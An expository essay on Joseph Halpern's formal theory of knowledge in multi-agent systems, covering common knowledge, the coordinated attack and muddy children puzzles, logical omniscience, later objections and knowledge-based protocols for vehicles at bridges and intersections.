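# Joseph Halpern on reasoning about knowledge and its relevance to multi-agent AI systems

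## What it means for a machine, or a group of machines, to know something

Reasoning about knowledge is the study of what agents know about the world and about one another's knowledge. An agent is anything that acts on its own information, such as a processor, a program, a robot or a person. Philosophers built the first logics of knowledge, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book on them. Computer scientists came to the subject through practical problems. Network designers habitually explain their work in terms of knowledge, but they traditionally left the word out of their formal proofs. For example, they say that once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived and can discard its copy. Joseph Halpern and his co-authors gave the word an exact meaning, both for a single machine and for a group of machines.

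Halpern, born on 29 May 1953, took a doctorate in mathematics and worked at IBM's Almaden research centre in California before becoming a professor of computer science at Cornell University in 1996. He chaired the department from 2010 to 2014, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026), and died on 13 February 2026, aged 72. He wrote his most honoured paper, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, with Yoram Moses; they presented it at a conference in 1984 and published the full version in 1990. It won the Gödel Prize in 1997 and the Dijkstra Prize in 2009, and both citations, SIGACT's *1997 Gödel Prize* (1999) and EATCS's *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2009), are for the paper alone. Halpern, Ronald Fagin, Moses and Moshe Vardi developed the same ideas at length in their textbook, *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995).

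### From local information to knowledge

In the textbook's running example, a sender has one bit, 0 or 1, to send to a receiver over an unreliable line. The line may lose a message in either direction in any round, so the sender repeats the bit every round until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements in the round after the bit arrives and never stops, because it cannot tell whether one got through. If it stops receiving messages, the sender may have received an acknowledgement, or the line may have lost the sender's last few messages. An acknowledgement of the acknowledgement would let the receiver stop, but then the sender could not tell whether that message had arrived.

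To say exactly who knows what here, Halpern and Moses start from what each agent has seen. An agent's *local history* at a given moment consists of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received since, with clock readings if it has a clock. A *run* is one complete possible history of everything, from the start onward, and a *point* is a run together with a time. A *protocol* is a rule that determines what an agent does based on its local information. The *system* is the set of all runs that are possible given the agents' protocols and their surroundings. This set includes everything relevant about the line. For instance, the line is unreliable if some runs in the set contain messages that never arrive.

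Two points are *indistinguishable* to agent i if i has the same local information at both. Agent i knows p at a point, written K_i p, when p is true at every point of the system that i cannot tell apart from that one. In symbols, with (r, t) for time t in run r:

Agent i knows p at time t in run r, written K_i p, if and only if p holds at every time t′ in every run r′ where i has the same local information as it has in r at t.

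Suppose the sender has sent its bit once and the bit has arrived. The system also contains a run in which the line lost that message. The sender has the same information in both runs, so it does not know that the receiver has the bit. The receiver sends an acknowledgement only after it has received the bit, so the receiver has the bit at every point where the sender has an acknowledgement. Once an acknowledgement arrives, the sender therefore knows that the receiver has the bit. The receiver never knows whether any of its acknowledgements arrived, because at every stage it has the same information as in some run where all of them were lost.

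The sender's knowledge depends on the line as well as on the sender's own state. If no run contained a lost message, a sender that remembered sending the bit would know that it had arrived, even without an acknowledgement. Knowledge also depends on memory, and Halpern and Moses let the analyst decide how much of it to count. An agent whose information is its complete history never loses track of what it once knew, but one whose information is only its current internal state can forget, because two different pasts may end in the same state. Even an agent whose information is the same at every point knows whatever is true throughout the system.

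### Properties of this knowledge

"Cannot tell apart" is an equivalence relation: every point is indistinguishable from itself, the relation runs in both directions, and it carries over from one pair of points to the next. From this, *Reasoning About Knowledge* derives five properties, which logicians group under the name S5:

- If an agent knows p and knows that p implies q, it knows q.
- An agent knows everything that is true at all points of the system.
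- If an agent knows p, then p is true.
- If an agent knows p, it knows that it knows p.
- If an agent does not know p, it knows that it does not know p.

Philosophers usually distinguish knowledge from belief mainly by requiring that whatever is known be true. In the model, this requirement holds because the actual point is always among the points that the agent cannot rule out, so whatever is true at all of them is true in fact. If the points the agent considers possible can exclude the actual one, the same formalism describes belief instead. The guarantee of truth therefore holds only if the list of runs, which the designer or analyst draws up, includes the actual run. An engineer who leaves out the runs in which noise on the line looks like an acknowledgement will credit the sender with "knowledge" that may be false.

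An outside observer ascribes this knowledge to the agent, which need not be aware of it or compute anything to get it, and may be unable to answer questions about it. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, even counts wires and message buffers as agents. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, compared this approach with an older one in AI, which looks for a machine's knowledge in its data structures. They preferred the external notion because it matches the way designers reason about their systems. Halpern and Moses thought that the question of what it means for a processor to know a fact has no unique correct answer, and that different applications call for different definitions.

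The 1986 paper also shows how much the possible states of knowledge depend on the details of the system. Suppose Alice, a robot, does not know whether p, but knows that either p is true and Bob, another robot, knows it, or p is false and Bob does not know that it is false. S5 allows this. But let p be "it is raining in San Francisco", and suppose the robots observe the weather, forget nothing, and then exchange honest messages that the weather cannot disrupt. Then Alice can never be in this state. If p were false, neither robot would know that it was false. Bob could then truthfully send "I don't know p", and Alice would work out that p is false. But two robots cannot discover the weather just by talking if neither had any information about it, so p must be true. The same argument holds at every point Alice cannot distinguish from the present one, so she knows p, contradicting the assumption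 that she does not.

Now let p be "the line between Alice and Bob is up", and suppose Alice sends Bob a "hello" that arrives. Alice is then in the state that the proof ruled out. The proof assumed that Bob could send a message when p is false, but he cannot do so when the line is down.

### What a group knows

"The group knows p" can mean several things, which Halpern and Moses arranged in a hierarchy. Each level has a simple test in terms of points. In the table, a step goes from one point to another that some member of the group cannot distinguish from the first.

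| Written | Meaning | p must be true at |
|---|---|---|
| D p | distributed knowledge: someone with all the members' information combined would know p | every point that all the members find indistinguishable from the present one |
| E p | everyone knows p | every point one step away |
| E^k p | everyone knows that everyone knows that … p, with "everyone knows" k times | every point k steps away |
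| C p | common knowledge: E^k p for every k, without end | every point any number of steps away |

Distributed knowledge is the weakest form of group knowledge. If Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol, then Alice and Charlie have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan, though neither knows it. Common knowledge is the strongest form. The philosopher David Lewis introduced it in his study of conventions, and traffic lights show why it is useful. A driver who knows that red means stop can't feel safe driving through a green light unless she knows that the other drivers know it too. The computer scientist John McCarthy described common knowledge as what "any fool" knows.

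Each level implies the ones below it:

C p ⇒ … ⇒ E^(k+1) p ⇒ E^k p ⇒ … ⇒ E p ⇒ D p ⇒ p

"Someone in the group knows p" falls between "everyone knows p" (E p) and distributed knowledge of p (D p). If several processors work from one shared memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. When each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, the levels are distinct, and Halpern and Moses point out that for each level there is a task that agents can perform with that level of knowledge but not with a lower one.

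### The muddy children

They illustrate this with an old puzzle. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them can tell that she is muddy, and they all answer simultaneously each time. The children are truthful and reason perfectly.

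Say that Alice and Bob are the muddy ones, and let m be "someone is muddy". Before the father speaks, everyone can see at least one muddy face, so everyone knows m and E m is true. But the only muddy face Alice sees is Bob's. For all she knows, her own is clean, in which case Bob sees no mud and does not know m. So Alice does not know that Bob knows m, and E² m is therefore false.

After the father's announcement, Alice knows that Bob knows m, which she did not know before. At the first question both say no, since each can see the other's mud. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen nobody muddy, concluded that he was muddy, and said yes. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way about her, and at the second question both say yes.

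In the muddy children puzzle, m is the fact that at least one child is muddy, and E^k m is m with "everyone knows that" applied k times. If k children are muddy, E^(k−1) m holds before the announcement of m, but the children need E^k m to work out who is muddy. After the announcement, they all answer no to the first k−1 questions, and the muddy ones answer yes to the kth. Without the announcement, they all answer no every time, even if ten of them are muddy.

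*Reasoning About Knowledge* illustrates the muddy children puzzle with a graph. Each possible situation is a string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each muddy child, and a line joins two situations if they differ in exactly one place, because the child in that place cannot tell them apart. For three children, the graph is a cube. A situation with k muddy children is k steps from the one where nobody is muddy, so before the father speaks, "at least one child is muddy" becomes false once "everyone knows that" is put in front of it k times. The father's announcement that at least one child is muddy removes the situation where nobody is. When every child answers no to his first question, the situations with one muddy child are removed too, and each further round of noes removes those with one more muddy child. Without the announcement, no situation is ever removed, because each child always considers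 it possible that she is clean and possible that she is muddy. Everybody can therefore predict the "no", and nobody learns anything from it.

The announcement has to be public. If the father told each child privately that someone was muddy, she would learn only what she could already see, and nothing would change. Even if the children had secretly planted microphones on one another, so that each knew all the others had heard the father, they would still lack common knowledge. A public announcement works because it puts all the children in a situation that they all know they are in. This assumes a good deal of common knowledge about everyone's hearing, honesty and intelligence. With three muddy children, if Alice thinks Bob might think that Charlie might not have heard, she cannot say yes to the third question, even if Charlie did hear. Machines that send each other messages have no obvious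 equivalent of a father speaking to the whole room, and they cannot gain common knowledge by sending more messages over an unreliable line, as the next section explains.

### Logical omniscience

The puzzle stipulates that the children reason perfectly. The definition of K_i makes the same assumption about every agent, and this is the standard objection to it. Hintikka had already named the problem *logical omniscience*. Step by step, it goes like this:

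1. An agent knows p when p is true at every point that it cannot rule out.
2. Every point obeys the laws of logic. If p is true there and q follows from p, then q is true there too.
3. So an agent that knows p knows everything that follows from p. Even an agent with no particular information knows every logical truth.
4. No real agent is like this. Some consequences take more computing than any agent can do.
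5. So K_i p does not describe what a real agent has when it knows something and acts on it.

This problem is most serious in cryptography. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message typically has enough information to determine its content, but lacks the secret key or the computing power to do without it. By the definition, the eavesdropper still knows the content, which would mean that no cipher of this kind keeps any secrets. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, add cases from distributed computing, where acting optimally can require knowledge that no fast algorithm is likely to find, and from game theory, where players may be unable to compute an equilibrium. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, reviewing the textbook in *Book Reviews*, pointed out more generally that neither people nor any system we build will have infinite, perfect reasoning abilities.

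Halpern did not dispute the argument, but he first answered that omniscience does no harm for many purposes. If K_i p means that p follows from i's information, omniscience is to be expected. It can even strengthen impossibility proofs, because if processors cannot perform a task using everything that follows from their complete histories, they cannot perform it however they are programmed. Halpern and his co-authors conceded that this answer doesn't help with an agent that has to act on what it knows, and they offered two main repairs.

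In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version that became standard, each agent has at each point a set of sentences of which it is aware. The agent has *implicit* knowledge of p when K_i p holds, and *explicit* knowledge when K_i p holds and p is also in the set. An agent can therefore fail to know a theorem explicitly because the theorem is not in its set. The meaning of "aware" is deliberately open. It can mean that the agent is familiar with all the terms in p, or that it can compute whether p is true within a certain time.

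The set of sentences an agent is aware of can contain anything unless the analyst restricts it. An agent may be aware of "p and q" without being aware of "q and p", and the model doesn't explain why a given sentence is in the set. The natural restriction is that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all the basic facts the sentence mentions. But Halpern and Rêgo (2006) observed in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* that, under this restriction, an agent can never know that it is unaware of a specific fact. The original language also couldn't express the thought that there is *something* one is unaware of, which is what a family doctor thinks when sending a patient to an oncologist. Halpern and Rêgo extended the logic to express this thought, but no procedure can decide in every case whether a sentence in the extended logic is valid.

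The other repair replaces step 1. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi split an agent's local state into data and an algorithm. Given a sentence p and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of p if the answer is "Yes". "No" means that the agent does not know p (which is different from knowing that p is false), and "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows p. The local state includes the algorithm because the agent must know which algorithm to use. If an agent could run either a program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No", one of them would be right about any given question, but the agent would learn nothing unless it knew which one to use.

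This distinguishes the intended recipient from the eavesdropper. Both have implicit knowledge of the message, but only the recipient has an efficient algorithm for extracting it. This also distinguishes a blackjack expert from a novice, since the expert may infer more from the same cards.

Algorithmic knowledge does not guarantee truth, because an algorithm can answer "Yes" when p is false. It is therefore a kind of belief unless the algorithm is *sound*, meaning that its "Yes" and "No" answers are always right. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound. If a sound algorithm also never answers "?", algorithmic knowledge coincides with K_i, and the agent is omniscient again. The useful algorithms lie between these two extremes, and few properties hold for all of them. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, later allowed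 for randomized algorithms that are sometimes wrong, and treated their answers as evidence.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi thought that when designers said a machine "knows" something, they often meant that its program could compute it. For example, a sender designed to stop once it "knows" that its message has arrived may receive a message from a third machine that could not exist unless the original had got through. The sender then has K_i knowledge of the arrival, but it will usually go on sending until the acknowledgement comes, because its program checks only for that. Similarly, if a program's instructions test what an agent knows, someone has to supply an algorithm for the test before the program can run.

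Without further restrictions, very little of the original theory survives these repairs. Halpern and Pucella compared awareness and algorithmic knowledge with two other proposals. One lists the sentences that an agent knows. The other denies step 2 by letting agents consider "impossible worlds" where logic fails. With any of the four, one can describe an agent that knows exactly the sentences on a given finite list. Such an agent might know p and know that p implies q without knowing q, or it might know nothing at all. None of the S5 properties survives, and the only laws left are those of ordinary propositional logic. In the awareness approach, requiring the agent to consider the actual world possible restores only one S5 property, that what the agent knows is true. Any further properties have to come from assumptions about the particular agent, such as what it is aware of or which algorithm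 it runs.

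## Common knowledge and why coordination can need it

Even agents that draw every consequence of what they know may be unable to coordinate. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, introduced by the database researcher Jim Gray in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops overlooking a valley where the enemy waits. If both attack at the same time, they win, but if only one attacks, it loses. Their generals have no plan yet, and one of them, General A, wants to arrange an attack for the next day. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost in the dark or be captured.

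Suppose nothing goes wrong that night. A proposes an attack at dawn, and B gets the message an hour later. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A waits for an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting, so B won't attack until he knows that the acknowledgement arrived. A must then send another message to confirm it, and A doesn't know whether that message arrived either.

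Halpern and Moses show by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough for a joint attack. If no message arrives, B knows nothing of the plan and there is no joint attack. Now suppose that k delivered messages are not enough but k+1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it were lost. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must then attack too, without having received it. So k messages were enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

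### Why a correct protocol never attacks

The induction proves that the generals fail, but it does little to explain what they lack. Halpern and Moses's explanation is that they lack common knowledge, and the argument has four premises:

1. Each general follows a deterministic protocol, so what he does depends only on his history and his clock.
2. The protocol is correct: in every run, if one general attacks, the other attacks at the same moment.
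3. If no message arrives, neither general attacks.
4. Messages can fail at any time, and a general who has heard nothing for a while cannot rule out that the other has heard nothing either.

The first two premises imply that whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking (Proposition 4). If both attack at some point, A also attacks at every point he cannot tell apart from it, because he has the same information there. By premise 2, B attacks at those points too, so A knows that both are attacking. B knows it for the same reason. Both generals therefore attack at every point one step away, where a step leads from one point to another that at least one general cannot tell apart from it. Repeating the argument shows that both attack at every point reachable in any number of steps, which is the condition for common knowledge.

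Premise 4 implies that messages cannot create common knowledge (Theorem 5). If a fact is common knowledge at a given time, it would also have been common knowledge at that time in a run that began in the same way, with the same clock readings, but in which no message had arrived. The proof removes the messages one by one, starting with the last. Suppose B received it. A has received nothing since, so A has the same information as in some run where that message was lost. If a fact is common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it is, so the same facts must be common knowledge at any two points that A cannot tell apart. Removing the last message therefore does not change what is common knowledge, and the same argument applies to each earlier message in turn.

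The generals do not attack in the run without messages (premise 3), so an attack is not common knowledge there. It is therefore not common knowledge in any other run (Theorem 5), so the generals never attack under any correct protocol (Proposition 4).

The muddy children needed only a finite number of levels of "everyone knows". The generals can reach any finite level if enough messengers get through, but no finite level is enough for them. Theorem 5 still allows facts to become common knowledge without messages. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

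*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves that agents who must act simultaneously, whether in an attack or any other task, need common knowledge of every necessary condition for their actions, provided that each agent knows when it is acting. For example, if two machines must release payments at the same instant, and only after a contract has been signed, they need common knowledge that it has been signed. Halpern and his co-authors proved in *Common knowledge revisited* that events that always happen to all the agents simultaneously are common knowledge when they happen, and that agents always gain common knowledge simultaneously.

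### Reliable messages and uncertain timing

Theorem 5's conclusion still holds if every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on how long it may take (Theorem 7). A general who has heard nothing still cannot rule out that his last message is on its way, and the proof of Theorem 5 relies only on that.

Even a known limit on message delay may not be enough for common knowledge. In Halpern and Moses's example, a robot called R2 sends a message without a timestamp to another robot, D2, at time t. It is common knowledge that the message arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds.

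- D2 knows that R2 sent the message as soon as it arrives.
- The message may have taken ε seconds, so R2 knows that D2 knows only at t + ε.
- D2 cannot tell whether the message was fast or slow. If it was fast, R2 will not be sure of its arrival until ε seconds after D2 received it, so D2 has to wait that long before knowing that R2 knows that D2 knows.
- If the message was slow, D2's wait ends at t + 2ε. R2 must allow for this, and so reaches the next level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" only at t + 2ε.

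Each further level of knowledge takes another ε seconds, so k levels take kε seconds. If ε is a thousandth of a second, R2 reaches a thousand levels after one second, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so it never arises.

If the message always took exactly ε seconds, and this were common knowledge, then at t + ε the two robots would have common knowledge that R2 had sent it. A shared clock also solves the problem, because R2 can write "sent at time t" on the message. Once the clock shows t + ε, both robots know that the message must have arrived, both know that they know this, and so on, even though R2 still does not know whether it was fast or slow.

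*Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives a similar example, in which two newspapers learn a secret through messages with known time limits. In one version, both papers know the secret after 3 time units. After 7, each knows that the other knows it, but it becomes common knowledge only after 9.

The shared clock works because it lets both robots' knowledge change at the same moment. Common knowledge always requires this, because whenever it holds, every member of the group knows that it holds, so nobody can acquire it before the others do.

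In real systems, neither the moment a machine starts nor the time a message takes is perfectly predictable. Halpern and Moses proved that in such systems, however small the uncertainty, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge (Theorem 8). Suppose one processor in a run starts slightly later, every message to it takes longer by the same amount, and every message from it takes that much less time. The other processors' histories don't change, and the late one has the same history as before, only shifted in time. A chain of such small shifts, each undetectable by at least one processor, leads from any point back to the start of the run, so whatever is common knowledge later was common knowledge at the start. The result also applies to people. Strictly speaking, the muddy children never gain common knowledge of what their father said, because they may not all take it in at exactly the same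 instant.

### How real systems coordinate anyway

Halpern and Moses acknowledged that this looks like a paradox, since real systems reach agreement and coordinate all the time. Their main answer was that only strictly simultaneous action needs common knowledge, and most tasks do not need strict simultaneity. They then defined weaker states of knowledge for weaker kinds of coordination.

To do so, they described common knowledge in a different way. When the father speaks, the children do not learn an infinite list of facts one at a time. They enter a state in which everyone knows both that someone is muddy and that they are all in this state. In general, common knowledge of p is a solution X of the equation

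X ≡ E(p ∧ X)

where E means "everyone knows" and ∧ means "and". Such a solution is called a *fixed point*. The equation has other solutions, including a statement that is always false, so Halpern and Moses take the *greatest* one, which is the solution that all the others imply.

Different definitions of E ("everyone knows") support different kinds of coordination. In *ε-common knowledge*, E means that each member knows at some moment within an interval of ε seconds that includes the present. This supports actions that all the agents perform within ε seconds of one another. R2 and D2 have ε-common knowledge as soon as R2 sends the message. In *eventual common knowledge*, E means that each member knows at some time during the run, which supports actions that every agent performs eventually.

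The equation is essential here because an endless list of levels is no longer equivalent to it. Suppose that every messenger between the generals gets through, and they keep acknowledging forever. Then it is true from the start that everyone will eventually know that A favours attacking, that everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know it, and so on at every level. But it is never eventual common knowledge that A favours attacking, because messages could have been lost.

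What the news in a message can become depends on the channel:

| Messages | Common knowledge | ε-common knowledge | Eventual common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| may get lost | no | no | no |
| always arrive, with no time limit | no | no | yes |
| always arrive at times that vary by at most ε | no | yes | yes |
| always arrive within a known time, carry a timestamp, and all agents share a clock | yes | yes | yes |

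Halpern and Moses also defined *timestamped common knowledge* for agents with separate clocks, in which each agent knows the fact when its own clock reads a particular time. If the clocks always agree, this is ordinary common knowledge, and if they are always within ε of each other, it implies ε-common knowledge. It suits protocols that work in numbered phases, where the clock reading can be, for example, "the end of phase 3". According to *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013), Ben-Zvi and Moses later studied agents that must act at precise time differences from one another.

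The first row of the table applies to the generals. Even if they would accept attacking at different times, the only protocols that guarantee that when one attacks the other eventually will are those in which neither ever attacks (Proposition 10). Halpern and Moses note that without this guarantee, a protocol can make a joint attack highly probable, but they leave the details to the reader. For example, A could send ten messengers and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger independently has an even chance of getting through, the chance that A attacks alone is about one in a thousand.

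Their other answer was that agents who falsely believe they have common knowledge can safely act on that belief if no agent ever gets information that contradicts it. Formally, there must be a smaller set of runs in which the belief is true whenever an agent holds it, and at every point of the full system, each agent must have the same information as at some point in the smaller set. For the muddy children, the smaller set contains the runs in which they all hear their father at the same instant. If they never discover that they heard him at slightly different times, they can reason as if they had all heard him at the same instant.

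Acting too early can still do harm. If R2 treats the message as common knowledge when sending it, and D2 does so when receiving it, R2 may be wrong for up to ε seconds. Similarly, while some sites in a distributed database have recorded a transaction and others have not, an action that depends on their agreement can go wrong.

### Objections and later definitions

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked what happens when players weigh a finite loss from failing to coordinate against the gain from succeeding. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), the philosopher Harvey Lederman uses a version in which a fair coin decides whether conditions are good or bad. Each player can wait, for a payoff of 0, or attack. If conditions are good and both attack, each gets 1, but in every other case an attacker loses 2. Only the first player learns the conditions.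 If they are good, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, and the computers then automatically answer every message they receive. Each message has, say, a one in ten chance of getting lost.

If the second player receives nothing, the probability that conditions are bad is 10/11. Even if he expects the first player to attack whenever conditions are good, attacking is worth at most −19/11 to him, so he waits. If the first player's computer has sent one message and received no answer, the probability that the message was lost is 10/19. If it was lost, the second player waits, so attacking is worth at most −11/19 to the first player, and she waits too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, because a player's last message is always more likely to have been lost than the answer to it. So players who are rational, and have common certainty of their rationality,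 never attack.

A joint attack can still be probable when messages are unreliable. If the computers sent only one message, with no replies, the first player could attack whenever conditions were good and expect a payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and the second could attack whenever the message arrived. Coordination fails in the original game because the exchange of replies is open-ended. Lederman mentions Rubinstein's observation that capping the number of messages makes coordination possible again. According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails if the game is changed to have more realistic timing, or more than two players who meet in public but never all together.

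Lederman thinks these predictions are wrong about what is rational. He imagines the generals having to explain to their queen that seventeen messages had not been enough to make them ready. In experiments on close variants of the problem, many people attack after a few messages. Lederman blames the assumption that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational, in the sense that neither attacks unless he believes the other will. If each general instead thinks the other might be a fanatic who attacks regardless, or might suspect *him* of being one, and so on, then the reasoning that kept them from attacking can fail at some level.

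In the electronic mail game, suppose the second general has received one message. He thinks there is a 60% chance that the first general will attack even without a reply, and a 40% chance that she will attack only if she gets one. Attacking then has an expected payoff of 7/19 for him, so he should attack. A general who expects the other to have these beliefs may also have reason to attack, even if both are rational. Lederman shows that the generals can have any finite number of levels of belief in each other's rationality and still rationally attack without common belief that they will.

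This does not refute Proposition 4, because premise 2 rules out every run in which one general attacks alone, while Lederman's models include situations in which one does. Lederman grants that guaranteed coordination may be a sensible requirement for a protocol, but considers it an unnatural assumption about rational people deciding what to do. His criticism counts against broader claims, such as the statement in Halpern's textbook that common knowledge is a prerequisite for "day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement", because people who accept some risk of acting alone can coordinate without common knowledge.

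In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), Lederman goes further and argues that people never have common knowledge or anything close to it. In his example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, stand in full view of each other on a game show and look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. They win money if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, which it obviously is. But things look slightly different to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to him. After about two hundred such steps, the height reaches 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

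Unlike Theorem 8, this argument does not depend on timing. It conflicts with *Common knowledge revisited*, which treats the objects on a table as common knowledge among the people sitting around it. Halpern and Moses could reply that Roman and Columba may act *as if* they had common knowledge, by assuming that the mast looks the same to both of them. If nothing ever reveals a difference, that assumption is safe, though not necessarily true. The argument is also weaker for programs that receive identical digital messages, since the contents do not look slightly different to each of them, but uncertainty about timing remains.

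Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, kept the idea that coordination involves common knowledge but changed the definition. They thought it absurd that variations in internet delay should prevent anything said in an online meeting from becoming common knowledge. Their definition ties each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent can observe, rather than to a single moment for everyone. When the sender sends a message, she knows that the receiver will know, when he receives it, that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on. Sending and receiving a message give common knowledge of its content in this sense exactly when every run contains both events or neither. The events can be hours apart, as with a note carried by a pigeon that always arrives.

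Their main example is a more fortunate pair of generals, who want to attack at sundown and need at least an hour to prepare. The first learns around noon that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who always arrives after one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, but both can recognise sundown. They do not get common knowledge in time under the old definition, but they do under the new one. The first general has it on sending the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives, so each can start preparing then. They still attack simultaneously because both wait for sundown.

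The old theorems still hold for the old definition, and the new definition does not help Gray's generals. If the messenger can be lost, then in some runs the message is sent but not received, so there is no common knowledge in the new sense either. The same is true of the electronic mail game. Independently, Friedenberg and Halpern proposed a related notion in 2023 for agents that follow a shared plan. As Gonczarowski and Moses describe it, *if and when* each agent acts, it believes that the other agent will believe the same if and when that agent acts. Because of the "if", the other agent need not act, so this kind of common belief can hold even in the electronic mail game.

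## Using knowledge to design and test systems of AI agents

Halpern and his co-authors used knowledge to design protocols as well as to analyse them. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, they describe *knowledge-based programs*, whose instructions test what an agent knows, as in "if you know p, do a". The sender and receiver with one bit to transmit give a simple example:

- Sender: if you do not know that the receiver knows the bit, send the bit.
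- Receiver: if you know the bit, but do not know that the sender knows that you know it, send an acknowledgement.

No computer can run these instructions directly, because the tests refer to all possible runs of the system. A designer therefore looks for an ordinary protocol that *implements* the program. To check a candidate, the designer lists every run it can produce, works out what each agent knows at each point, and compares the candidate's actions with those the tests require. If they always match, the candidate implements the program.

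The familiar protocol implements this program on a line that can lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, because until then it does not know that the receiver has the bit. The receiver never stops acknowledging, because it never knows that the sender knows this. If the line always delivers messages within the round, a different protocol implements the same program, in which the sender sends the bit once and the receiver sends nothing.

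What agents know depends on their protocol, which is itself supposed to depend on what they know. Because of this circularity, a knowledge-based program may have one implementation, several or none. Suppose two robot vehicles, Alice and Bob, always arrive together at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge and must decide at the same instant whether to go or wait.

- Give both of them the program "go if you know that the other will wait; otherwise wait". This has two implementations. In one, Alice always goes and Bob always waits, and in the other it is the reverse.
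- Now let Alice go only if she knows that Bob will go, and let Bob go only if he knows that Alice will wait. This has no implementation. If Alice goes, Bob waits, so she should have waited. If she waits, Bob goes, so she should have gone.

The trouble comes from tests that concern the agents' future actions. If the agents share a clock and every test concerns only the past and present, there is exactly one implementation, apart from differences that never affect behaviour. The agents' initial knowledge determines what they do in the first round, which determines what they can know after it, and so on.

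### Knowing before acting

If a vehicle must never enter the bridge unless it is clear, the vehicle must *know* that the bridge is clear before it enters. Moses called this the *knowledge of preconditions principle* in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*: if an act requires p, the agent must know p when it acts. The proof is the first step of the argument about the generals. An agent that acts at one point also acts at every point it cannot tell apart from that one, so p must be true at all of them.

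The principle assumes that the agent's own information determines whether it acts. If a remote operator watches the bridge and releases the vehicle's brakes only when the bridge is clear, the vehicle will enter only at those times, but it need not know that the bridge is clear. The principle also assumes that the requirement is strict. A designer who accepts an occasional collision only has to make it probable that the bridge is clear when the vehicle enters.

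### Vehicles at an intersection

Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, applied these ideas to vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights. The vehicles queue in their lanes, and in each round the vehicle at the front of a lane either goes or waits. Two moves are compatible if two vehicles can make them in the same round without colliding, and the list of compatible moves is fixed. Each vehicle knows the time, its lane, its intended exit and whether it is at the front. A protocol must be safe (vehicles with incompatible moves never go in the same round) and live (every vehicle eventually gets through).

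By Moses's principle, a vehicle can go only if it knows that nobody with an incompatible move is going. As on the bridge, this does not settle who goes. Alpturer and colleagues therefore rank the lanes, and let the top rank pass from lane to lane. In its simplest form, their program is:

A vehicle goes if it knows that it is at the front of its lane and that its move is compatible with the moves of all higher-ranked vehicles that are about to go. Otherwise it waits.

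This test also concerns what other vehicles are about to do, but the ranking keeps the decisions from being circular. The top-ranked vehicle's decision depends on no other vehicle's, the second's depends only on the first's, and so on. Alpturer and colleagues prove that the program has exactly one implementation, and that it is safe (Proposition 8) and live (Proposition 9). It is also *lexicographically optimal*, which means that no other correct protocol is better. One protocol is better than another on the same arrivals if, in the first round where they let different vehicles through, it lets through every vehicle the other does and at least one more. Since only the first difference counts, this does not guarantee the shortest total wait.

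What the implementation looks like depends on what the vehicles can tell each other. Without any messages, each vehicle has to allow for every move that a higher-ranked lane might make, and the optimal protocol is essentially a traffic light (Proposition 10). In the other case that they work out, the vehicles at the front broadcast their lane and intended exit. Each vehicle then goes through the higher-ranked lanes in order and makes a list of moves to avoid:

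- If a lane's vehicle has announced a move that is compatible with the list, add the move.
- If it has announced an incompatible move, leave it out, because that vehicle will wait.
- If the lane is silent, add every move from it that is compatible with the list.

The vehicle goes if its move is compatible with everything on the list (Proposition 11). Suppose lane 1 ranks first, lane 2's vehicle wants to turn across lane 1's path, and lane 3's move conflicts with lane 2's but not with lane 1's. If lane 3's vehicle hears both broadcasts, it goes, because it knows that lane 2's vehicle will wait. If lane 2 is silent, lane 3's vehicle may have to wait for a vehicle that isn't there.

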